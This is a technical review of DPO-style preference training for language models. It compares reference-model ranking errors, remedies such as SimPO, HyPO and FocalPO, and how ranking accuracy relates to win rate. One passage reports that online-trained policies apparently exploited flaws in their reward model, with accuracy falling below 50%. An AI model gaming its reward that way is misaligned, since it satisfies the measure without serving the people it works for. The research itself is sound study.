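The main limitation is that all nine runs used a single dataset, HH-RLHF. It generally has one label per pair and many pairs in which neither response is clearly better, so overfitting may start earlier than it would on data with clearer preferences. Chen and colleagues expect the result to hold on other datasets because the theorem doesn't depend on the dataset, but the theorem gives only the threshold, not how often training reaches it.

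### Which pairs were hard to correct

Because c depends only on the reference model, developers can identify the hard pairs before training. Chen and colleagues give several examples from the Pythia runs, with each pair's loss averaged over the three seeds.

| Prompt | c | Loss after training | How Chen and colleagues classify the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a VPN | 457.6 | 3.05 | Hard to learn |
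| Bath toys for children | 423.4 | 2.2 | Hard to learn |
| Whether brainwashing is real | 418.7 | 0.95 | Hard to learn |
| Putting heavy things in a piano | 0.26 | 0.86 | Easy to flip |
| A holiday in Austria | 0.28 | 0.19 | Easy to flip |
| Skills for a receptionist | 0.45 | 0.16 | Easy to flip |

In the three hard pairs, the preferred response is long and the rejected one much shorter. More generally, Chen and colleagues observe that the hard examples are substantially longer than the easy ones and have more ambiguous labels. Another rater could easily have reversed the label of the bath toy pair, for example. The preferred response is a list of 20 items, including shaving foam and a thermometer, that breaks off mid-line, while the rejected one is a short paragraph that mainly recommends a large waterproof toy horse.

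All three hard pairs ended with an average loss above the starting value of 0.693. A loss above that value means the implicit reward favours the rejected response, so for each pair, training moved the policy further in the wrong direction in at least one of the three runs. This doesn't follow from the theorem. Length may be the cause, since other researchers have found that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and a small drop per token adds up to a larger drop over a longer response.

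The piano pair's loss also ended above 0.693, although its reference error was tiny. Neither response is very good, and the preferred one suggests calling the instrument a "dumpster fire piano". A small c means that the policy needs only a small change to rank the pair correctly, but updates from thousands of other pairs can still move it in the wrong direction.

The published values of c for the pairs described as easy to learn look unreliable. For one pair, the reference model supposedly gives the rejected reply, "What is a twice-baked potato?", a log-probability 675.9 nats lower than that of the preferred reply. The rejected reply has about eight tokens, so their average log-probability would have to be below −84. No ordinary language model would assign such a low probability to such a plain question.

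### How the learning signal fades

Yuan and colleagues explain the failure through the gradient of the loss. When DPO trains on a pair, the strength of the push towards the preferred response is proportional to the weight

$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta + c)\big)$$

At the start of training, this weight is 0.5 for every pair, whether or not the reference model ranks it correctly. The weight falls as the policy improves on the reference model. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, most of this drop can happen before the policy ranks the pair correctly. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction".

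In their example, β is 1, the reference model's log-ratio is −3 (so c is 3), and the policy's log-ratio is −1. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but the weight has fallen to σ(−2), or 0.119. Without the reference term, the weight would be σ(1), or 0.731. The table shows how the values for this pair change during training.

| Policy's log-ratio Δ_θ | Ranking | Weight in DPO | Weight without the reference term |
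|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (start) | Wrong | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| −1 | Wrong | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 0 | Just correct | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.007 | 0.119 |

The example makes the effect look stronger than it usually is, because β = 1 is unusually high for DPO. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their own controlled comparison, which would give nearly equal weights of 0.495 and 0.502 in the second row. At that setting, the weight falls noticeably only on pairs with reference errors of around 100 nats or more. Large differences in length can produce such errors, so the mechanism is still relevant, but it can't explain why small errors go uncorrected.

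*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) gives more evidence that fading matters. Qu, Han and colleagues tracked the same kind of weight during DPO training and found that it decayed, and that a larger β made it decay faster early on. They then measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 prompts with those from GPT-4 Turbo. For Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, was 19.2% at β = 0.01, 8.7% at β = 0.1 and 6.6% at β = 0.8. The SFT model scored 6.8%, so DPO training at β = 0.8 did not improve the win rate.

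Their method, LSC-DPO, keeps β fixed until the weight falls to a set level, then adjusts β to hold the weight near a target, about 0.4 in their main experiments. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3 8B. Changing β on a fixed schedule helped much less, giving 19.1% to 20.3% for Llama 3 8B. However, LSC-DPO uses the same β for every pair in a batch, so it doesn't single out wrongly ranked pairs. Qu and colleagues judged it by win rates, chat scores and training diagnostics, which leaves open whether it corrects more rankings than DPO.

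### Removing the reference model

The most direct remedy is to remove the reference model from the loss, as SimPO does. Meng and colleagues use the average log-probability per token as the reward and add a target margin γ, by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

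The algebra behind Theorem 4.1 shows that the length-normalized ranking here is correct exactly when the loss is at most log(1 + e^γ), which is 1.31 for a typical γ of 1. This condition is much simpler than the theorem's because the threshold is the same for every pair, however badly the starting model ranked it. The weight on a pair also stays high until the policy itself ranks it correctly.

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, starting from both a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version of each. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, which compares models with an older GPT-4 on 500 difficult prompts, the margin was 1.2 to 7.5 points.

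Removing the reference model alone doesn't explain these gains. When Meng and colleagues also removed the length normalization, the length-controlled win rate of the pretrained Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. The instruction-tuned model's win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1%, below DPO's 26.8%. Without length normalization, the loss uses total log-probabilities, the quantity that raw ranking accuracy compares, and models trained with it wrote long, repetitive text. The reference model in DPO partly corrects for length, so a method that drops it needs another correction.

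SimPO's advantage over DPO also varies between studies. Qu and colleagues found SimPO only half a point ahead on Llama 3 8B and slightly behind on Qwen3 8B.

### Ignoring the reference model where it is wrong

HyPO, which Yuan and colleagues published in February 2026, changes DPO only on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, where it sets the reference model's log-ratio to zero. In the notation used here, the loss becomes

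$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta + \min\{0, c\})\big)$$

Each pair then gets the larger of the two weights in the previous table, which is the DPO weight where the reference model ranks the pair correctly and the reference-free weight where it ranks the pair incorrectly. In the example with β = 1, this raises the weight at a policy log-ratio of −1 from 0.119 to 0.731.

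Yuan and colleagues argue that choosing a better reference model is not enough, because even a model trained with SimPO ranks about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs wrongly.

They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across 12 comparisons: two AlpacaEval 2 scores and one Arena-Hard score for each of four starting models. Relative gains look large when the baseline is low. The largest, 76%, was a rise from 7.9% to 13.9% on Arena-Hard. The average absolute gain is about nine percentage points.

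The change to the loss accounts for only part of that gain. The full HyPO recipe also uses a SimPO-trained model as its reference and adds a fixed margin to the loss. Averaged over the AlpacaEval 2 scores of the two Llama 3 models, HyPO beat DPO by 8.9 points with these two additions and by 4.7 points without them.

Yuan and colleagues also compared DPO and HyPO using the same starting model, reference model and settings. HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons. This is better evidence that ignoring a mistaken reference model helps, though the lead is far smaller than one would expect from the headline figure.

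HyPO has a clear weakness when labels are wrong. If the reference model disagrees with a mistaken label, DPO's weight on that example shrinks as the policy moves towards the label, while HyPO keeps training the policy towards it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify label noise in this way.

### Giving wrongly ranked pairs less weight

Because DPO rarely corrects wrong rankings, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggested in *FocalPO* that training may work better if it concentrates on pairs the model can already order correctly. Their method multiplies the DPO loss by p^0.05, where p is the model's estimated probability that the preferred response wins. This factor is close to 1 when p is high and shrinks as p approaches zero.

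FocalPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% to 54.7% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral 7B. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.5 points for Llama and 0.7 points for Mistral. FocalPO beat SimPO in most of these comparisons, although SimPO had the higher raw win rate with Mistral.

The change is milder than the description suggests. The next table gives the weights that follow from the gradient formula in the paper.

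| Implicit reward margin | Order by implicit reward | DPO weight | FocalPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| −2 | Wrong | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0 | Tied | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | Right | 0.119 | 0.118 |

FocalPO still gives a pair with a margin of −2 about six times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2. It sharply reduces the weight only of pairs the model gets badly wrong. Its gains may therefore come more from limiting the influence of a few extreme pairs, some of them probably mislabelled, than from focusing on correctly ranked pairs.

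Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse, multiplying the loss by 1 − p to emphasise difficult pairs, and got a lower win rate than DPO. But this version reduces weights proportionally much more than FocalPO does. It cuts the weight of a pair with a margin of 2 from 0.119 to 0.028, while FocalPO cuts the weight of a pair with a margin of −2 only from 0.88 to 0.71. A gentler emphasis on difficult pairs might have worked better.

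### Why opposite remedies can both help

Compared with DPO, HyPO gives wrongly ranked pairs more weight and FocalPO gives them less, yet both produce higher win rates. This conflict arises largely because the two methods define a wrong ranking differently. HyPO adds the extra weight when the reference model's probabilities favour the rejected response. FocalPO uses the implicit reward, so it counts a pair as correct as soon as the policy has improved on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

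On a pair with β = 0.1 and c = 50, training may raise the policy's log-ratio from −50 to −30. The policy still makes the rejected response about 10¹³ times as probable as the preferred one. But the implicit reward margin is 2, so FocalPO treats the pair as correct and gives it a weight of 0.118, almost the same as DPO's. HyPO gives it a weight of 0.953, which restores the training signal that fades under the other two methods.

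HyPO and FocalPO have directly opposite effects only when the reference model is wrong and training has made the policy worse, as with the VPN pair. HyPO strengthens the training update from such a pair, while FocalPO weakens it. Which is better depends on whether the label is right, which may vary between datasets.

Chen and colleagues measured the policy's own probabilities. The implicit reward makes no ranking mistakes before training, because every pair is tied until training begins. Liu and colleagues blur the distinction between the two measures when they describe the original finding as a failure to correct mistakes that the implicit reward model makes before training.

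The remedies are hard to compare by win rate because the baseline varies so much between studies. The table below gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. All three studies fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B on the UltraChat dataset and then trained it on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Meng and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 24.3 | 19.2 |
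| IPO | 14.4 | – | 8.6 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| FocalPO | – | 27.2 | – |
| HyPO, loss change only | – | 28.8 | – |
| HyPO, full recipe | – | 34.7 | – |
| LSC-DPO | – | – | 22.7 |

DPO's score varies by six points, and some remedies beat it by less than that. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the plain version of HyPO scores only 1.6 points above FocalPO, which is about one standard error for a benchmark of this size, and it scores below SimPO. These results don't establish that correcting more rankings is the best way to raise win rates.

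Few of the studies measure both ranking accuracy and win rate. Liu and colleagues report win rates and scores on knowledge and reasoning tests, but no ranking accuracy. Meng and colleagues compare SimPO's win rate with its reward accuracy, which is its length-normalized ranking accuracy. As they increased the target margin, the accuracy kept rising, while the win rate rose and then fell. Yuan and colleagues report raw ranking accuracy and win rates for three objectives trained from the same Llama 3 8B model.

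| Objective | Ranking accuracy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 56.3% | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| HyPO, loss change only | 60.4% | 28.8% | 28.5% |

Ranking accuracy and length-controlled win rate rise together here, but three models are too few to show that one causes the other. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the reference term in DPO more systematically and measured both outcomes at each setting.

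## Experiments comparing ranking accuracy with win rate

If training a model to rank responses better also made it write better ones, ranking accuracy and win rate would rise and fall together. Three studies have tracked a form of accuracy alongside win rate during preference training. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 study of overoptimization, measured implicit reward accuracy, which depends on how far training has shifted each response's probability from the reference model's. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the same quantity with a newer model and judge.

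| | Chen and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measure | Ranking accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
| Models | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Preference data | HH-RLHF | Summaries of Reddit posts | HH-RLHF |
| Judge | GPT-4, as set up for AlpacaEval | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 |
| Opponent | Reference model | Summary in the dataset | Reference model |
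| Responses judged per model | 500 | 256 | 1,000 |
| 95% sampling error at a win rate of 50% | ±4.4 points | ±6.1 points | ±3.1 points |

The evidence is narrow. No model in the table has more than 8 billion parameters, every judge is a language model, and all three studies describe the relationship from plots without giving a correlation coefficient.

### Checkpoints during DPO training

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during one epoch of DPO. At each checkpoint they computed ranking accuracy and had the model answer 500 prompts from the training set. The judge compared these answers with the reference model's. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so its expected initial win rate is 50%.

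Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test data was still declining when win rate began to fall, so this wasn't overfitting in the usual sense. A developer who followed the common practice of keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would therefore have chosen a model whose win rate had already fallen from its peak. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead.

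Ranking accuracy varied little in this experiment. Chen and colleagues call the gain "modest", and a model that corrects fewer than 10% of its wrong rankings can gain only about five percentage points. The experiment therefore shows how win rate behaves when ranking accuracy changes slightly, but not what would happen if a method raised ranking accuracy from 47% to 80%.

Chen and colleagues also plotted both measures against how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values. They concluded that ranking accuracy predicts win rate while the model is close to the reference model. Deng and colleagues later cited this as a result about KL divergence, but KL divergence measures how much the model's output distribution has changed. The size of a change in the weights does not determine the size of the change in output.

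Within a single run, the weights generally move further from their initial values as training goes on, so comparing its checkpoints can't separate the effect of distance from that of training time.

### Changing the weight of the reference model

The second experiment varied the role of the reference model directly. Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference log-ratio in the DPO loss by a constant γ:

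$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta + \gamma c)\big)$$

As before, Δ_θ is the policy's log-ratio and c is the reference log-ratio, which is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. This γ is unrelated to the target margin in SimPO. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model from the loss, although training still starts from that model.

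In one experiment, Pythia 2.8B was trained for five epochs with each of nine values of γ, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and the best model for each value was scored. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction for γ of 1.25 and above, a range that just excludes ordinary DPO (γ = 1).

Only four of the nine values are 1.25 or higher, which leaves three steps between them. Two unrelated measures would move in the same direction at all three steps about one time in eight, so this result is weak evidence at best.

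It's also unclear whether closeness to the reference model explains the pattern. Algebraically, the modified loss is the same as ordinary DPO with a different reference model, whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y | x)^γ. When γ is above 1, this new reference model favours the original's likely responses even more strongly than the original does. A large γ therefore pulls the policy towards a sharpened version of the original rather than towards the original itself.

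The next table shows the effect at the start of training with β = 0.1. The wrongly ranked pair has c = 10 and the correctly ranked pair has c = −10. The weight is how strongly training pushes the model towards the preferred response.

| γ | Loss needed to correct the wrong pair | Initial weight, wrong pair | Initial weight, correct pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
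| 1 | 0.313 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

With a low γ, training concentrates on pairs the reference model ranks incorrectly, and with a high γ it concentrates on pairs already in the right order. In extreme cases, a high γ even trains the policy to favor the rejected response more strongly. The made-up pair used earlier has c = 33, so the policy's log-ratio starts at −33. If 75% of raters prefer the chosen response, the optimal log-ratio is −22 at γ = 1, an improvement, but −55 at γ = 2.

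γ changes which pairs the model learns from and what it is supposed to learn, as well as how far it moves from the reference model. Any of these could affect whether ranking accuracy and win rate are correlated. A cleaner test would keep the ordinary loss and directly limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

### Implicit reward accuracy across 63 training runs

Rafailov and colleagues tested many more models. They trained Pythia models of three sizes with three objectives and seven values of β for each objective, which makes 63 runs. The objectives were DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), whose loss on a pair falls to zero once the reward margin reaches 1. All the models had supervised fine-tuning on the same summarization data, then one epoch of preference training on about 92,000 pairs. The researchers randomly swapped the order of the two summaries to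 offset the judge's bias towards one position.

Win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When β allowed a large divergence, models tended to reach their best win rate after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1B models deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B models trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In a smaller check with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, DPO and SLiC produced similar curves.

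To describe the curve, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from earlier research on RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here R is the win rate, rather than the true reward as in the original research, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log d equals a/b − 1. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data suggest that win rate rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't favor this formula over the quadratic.

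Implicit reward accuracy predicted win rate poorly. For DPO and SLiC, the two had little or no correlation. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy had no visible relationship with win rate. Training loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

This finding and the strong correlation that Chen and colleagues found early in training could both be true even if the two studies had measured accuracy the same way. Suppose accuracy at five checkpoints is 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%, and win rate is 50%, 55%, 58%, 55% and 50%. The correlation is 0.99 over the first three checkpoints and zero over all five. Pooling models from before and after the peak in win rate can therefore hide a relationship that holds on each side of it.

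Sampling error would weaken the correlation further. Rafailov and colleagues measured both accuracy and win rate on 256 held-out prompts, so each figure has an error of around six points. Differences in accuracy between models of the same size could easily be smaller than that.

Zhang and Ranganath cite this study as evidence that reward accuracy and ranking accuracy both correlate little with win rate. The study supports the claim only for implicit reward accuracy, because nobody computed ranking accuracy for these models, and after DPO the two measures often order the same pair differently.

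### A newer model and judge

He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF and then trained it with DPO, trying values of β between 0.001 and 0.5. Their "preference accuracy" is implicit reward accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs with human labels. They measured win rate by having GPT-5.2 compare 1,000 of the model's responses with the reference model's.

As KL divergence increased, preference accuracy kept improving, while win rate peaked and then declined. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with ranking accuracy, so it doesn't depend on one accuracy measure, an old model or a GPT-4 judge. Accuracy was measured on pairs outside the training set, so the model wasn't merely memorizing labels.

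Careful tuning can largely prevent the decline in win rate. In the DPO run that He and colleagues used to compare computing requirements, win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%, a difference well within sampling error. The larger declines occurred at higher KL divergences than a developer monitoring win rate would choose.

The two measures also diverged when the researchers changed the amount of training data. They trained models on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of HH-RLHF and tuned each method separately at each size. Preference accuracy levelled off at about half of the dataset, but win rate continued to improve well beyond that. Accuracy therefore did not reflect the later improvement in responses, just as it did not reflect the deterioration in the KL comparison.

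A high KL divergence doesn't always mean a low win rate. Ultra-DPO, which He and colleagues propose, adds a second term to the DPO loss. The policy generates new responses during training, and the extra term rewards those that score highly under the policy's own implicit reward.

| Method | KL divergence from the reference model | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.9 | 84.9% |
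| Ultra-DPO | 46.8 | 87.8% |
| DICE, first round | 61.6 | 82.9% |

DICE is an earlier method that finishes DPO and then trains on the model's own responses, ranked by implicit reward. Ultra-DPO moved almost three times as far from the reference model as DPO did, by this measure, and still had a higher win rate. How far a model can safely move therefore depends on the training method, and a rule such as "accuracy predicts win rate while KL is below 20" would not transfer between methods.

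### Training on the model's own responses

He and colleagues also trained the same model with RLHF, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. The learned reward and the win rate rose together over the whole range they tested.

The reward in this RLHF comparison is the average score of the policy's own new responses. It is an on-policy measure like win rate, so the comparison is not evidence that ranking accuracy tracks win rate in RLHF. The DPO curve uses responses that someone else wrote beforehand, so the contrast between the two curves could come from the training method, the choice of measure, or both.

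An experiment by Zhang and Ranganath is consistent with the GRPO result. They used PPO to train Pythia 2.8B on objectives designed to optimize win rate directly. They varied the form of the objective, the model that predicts preferences and the strength of the KL penalty across two datasets, for a total of 72 settings. They also trained their own judge model and used it both to relabel all the preference data and to determine the win rates, so the training labels and the final evaluation used the same standard for which response was better.

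Settings with a lower training loss tended to have a higher win rate on test prompts, with a p-value of about 0.00008. If the test included all 72 settings, that corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly −0.45 between loss and win rate. Like the reward in GRPO, this loss depends on responses that the policy samples during training. The relationship is only moderate, and the loss values are hard to compare because the form of the loss varies between settings.

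Some results suggest that implicit reward accuracy is even less informative for models trained on their own responses. He et al. tested PPO, GRPO, two other RLHF algorithms, and online versions of DPO, IPO and SimPO, which label new responses with a reward model. As KL divergence grew, the accuracy of these models on human-labelled pairs eventually fell below 50%. Yet the best models trained with these methods beat the reference model in 81% to 85% of comparisons, about as often as the best offline models.

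He et al. interpret the low accuracy as a sign that the policies were exploiting flaws in the reward model. That may be right, but they don't list accuracy and win rate for the same online models, so the models with the lowest accuracies may have moved much further from their starting point than the ones with the highest win rates.

They also checked whether the implicit reward could rank the policy's own responses. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, they sampled two responses and asked GPT-5.2 which was better. The implicit reward agreed with the judge on 60.3% of pairs after a fifth of an epoch, but on only 54.6% at the end of training. If these checkpoints come from the main Ultra-DPO run, win rate peaked when agreement was near its lowest. The drop in agreement may simply be because a better policy writes two good answers more often, which makes the pairs harder for both the judge and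 the implicit reward to rank.

### Comparing training methods

The comparisons so far have mostly followed one method at a time, but a developer choosing between methods also needs to know whether the one with the higher ranking accuracy produces the better assistant. Deng and colleagues report ranking accuracy and win r

ates for several methods, though they don't calculate a correlation. The table gives their figures for DPO, SimPO and AMaPO, in that order, as percentages, with length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2.

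| Starting model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 69.7 / 78.0 / 79.3 | 55.8 / 56.5 / 58.1 | 15.1 / 21.5 / 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 64.7 / 78.1 / 77.3 | 54.6 / 56.9 / 58.6 | 18.2 / 22.0 / 26.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 82.2 / 81.4 / 82.9 | 53.2 / 54.9 / 55.5 | 26.8 / 32.1 / 34.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 / 84.5 / 84.0 | 53.4 / 55.7 / 56.5 | 40.3 / 44.7 / 46.1 |

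Among methods applied to the same starting model, ranking accuracy is a good guide to win rate. For every starting model, the three methods rank in the same order by RM-Bench accuracy as by AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Accuracy on UltraFeedback agrees with win rate in nine of the 12 pairwise comparisons, and in the other three the methods differ in accuracy by less than one point. Earlier results from Yuan and colleagues for three objectives fit this pattern.

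Ranking accuracy and win rate agree less closely when a fourth method, α-DPO, is included. In five of the 24 comparisons on RM-Bench, the method with higher accuracy had the lower win rate, and all five involve α-DPO. For example, with the pretrained Mistral model, α-DPO had the highest accuracy of the four methods (58.4%), but its win rate of 17.2% was below those of SimPO and AMaPO.

Across starting models, the relationship between ranking accuracy and win rate depends on the test used to measure accuracy. Over the 12 models in the table, the correlation with win rate is about 0.76 for accuracy on UltraFeedback and −0.18 for accuracy on RM-Bench. Every instruction-tuned model has a much higher win rate than its pretrained counterpart but scores one to three points lower on RM-Bench, so using RM-Bench to choose between them would have selected the one with the lower win rate each time.

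There are two more reasons for caution. The accuracies for SimPO and AMaPO are length-normalized, but those for DPO may not be. When only SimPO and AMaPO are compared, the method with the higher UltraFeedback accuracy also has the higher win rate for only two of the four starting models, which is no better than chance.

The win rates and accuracies may also come from different copies of the models. For at least three of the starting models, the DPO and SimPO win rates match those that Meng and colleagues published in 2024 to the first decimal place. Deng and colleagues probably reused those figures or evaluated the same released models. If they reused the figures and trained new models to measure accuracy, the two columns describe separate training runs.

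One experiment in the paper avoids both problems because it varies only one setting of one method. Deng and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama 3 8B with AMaPO at several values of β. AMaPO has no reference model, and its β scales the average log-probabilities and the margin. They measured ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback's test set and length-controlled win rate. Both rose and then fell as β increased, with the best results at a β of about 3.

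In the DPO experiments, by contrast, accuracy kept rising after win rate had started to fall. Choosing β by ranking accuracy would have produced a good model with AMaPO but would have failed for the DPO models that He and colleagues trained. The two results aren't strictly comparable, though, because He and colleagues used implicit reward accuracy.

### Similar ranking accuracy, different win rates

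Released models provide another check, because preference training usually raises win rates and the survey by Chen and colleagues includes models from before and after such training. The best example is Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B trained with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback. Deng and colleagues give win rates for a Mistral 7B model trained with the same recipe. The table combines the two sources.

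| Measure | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, ranking accuracy on HH-RLHF (test) | 46.2% | 46.5% |
| Zephyr, ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Zephyr, length-normalized ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Same recipe, length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4% | 15.1% |
| Same recipe, raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2% | 12.5% |

DPO nearly doubled the length-controlled win rate, while ranking accuracy changed by less than one point on each dataset. The AlpacaFarm pairs are particularly relevant because their prompts come from the AlpacaEval collection. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the rise in win rate is far too large to be chance.

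The accuracy and the win rates may come from different copies of the model, but the copies would have to differ a great deal to change the conclusion. In the study by Deng and colleagues, the pretrained Llama 3 8B was trained with the same recipe, and its length-controlled win rate rose even more, from 6.2% after SFT to 18.2% after DPO.

Models can also have similar ranking accuracy despite a much larger difference in ability. When ranking by total probability, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B Chat both rank 40.2% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly. But GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so almost any judge would prefer the chat model's answers.

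## Why ranking ability and response quality can diverge

A model can learn to order a preference pair correctly while its own answers get worse. In a made-up example, a prompt has only four possible responses, from best to worst: good, chosen, rejected and bad. The preference dataset contains one pair, the chosen and the rejected response.

| Response | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the trained policy | Chance of beating a reference response | Contribution to the policy's win rate |
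|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.1120 |
| Chosen | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0250 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Bad | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0400 |

The judge always picks the better response, and a tie counts as half a win. The reference model produces the good response with probability 0.4 and one of the other three with probability 0.6. The good response ties with itself and beats the other three, so its win rate is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Averaging the win rates of all four responses, weighted by the policy's probability of producing each, gives an overall win rate of 0.1795, or about 18%.

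The reference model ranked the pair wrongly, giving the chosen response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected response 0.3. The policy makes the chosen response five times as probable as the rejected one, which raises ranking accuracy from 0% to 100% and, with β = 0.1, lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.597. But the policy's win rate against the reference model has dropped from 50% to 18%.

### What the loss leaves open

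For a given reference model, the DPO loss on this pair depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two responses. Dividing both probabilities by ten would leave the loss unchanged, but the probability removed would have to go to other responses, and the loss doesn't determine which ones. If the policy had given 0.80 to the good response and 0.14 to the bad one, the loss would be the same and the win rate would be 67%.

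Known vote shares for three pairs that link all four responses would determine every ratio, and therefore every probability, at the optimum. But a real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and a dataset usually contains only two of them.

In their study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues show that the loss can have infinitely many minima, some of which put probability on responses outside the data. In their simplest case there are three responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, any policy that does the same minimises the loss, even if it gives nearly all its probability to the third. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that weren't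 in the data.

Large language models often generalise usefully from the pairs they are trained on, which is presumably why DPO works as well as it does, but the DPO loss doesn't guarantee this. RLHF averages the reward over the policy's own responses, so a policy that produced the bad response 80% of the time would score poorly, provided the reward model gave that response a low reward.

### Likelihood displacement

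In the example, the probability of the chosen response fell from 0.20 to 0.05. This often happens in real training too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both probabilities falling in a Pythia 410M model trained on Anthropic's preference data.

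Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to a response that is just as good, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse responses.

One experiment tested whether complicated data were to blame by using only one prompt and two single-token responses. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, the model was trained with DPO on that one prompt. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

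| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space; "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

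The first row is harmless because a different spelling of "yes" means the same thing. In the other three rows, the paired tokens had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

The explanation lies in the output weights, which turn the model's internal representation into a score for each token. Training on a pair moves the representation in the direction W_w − W_l, the difference between the two tokens' weights. If the weights themselves stay fixed, the score of any token z changes in proportion to

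$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l \rangle$$

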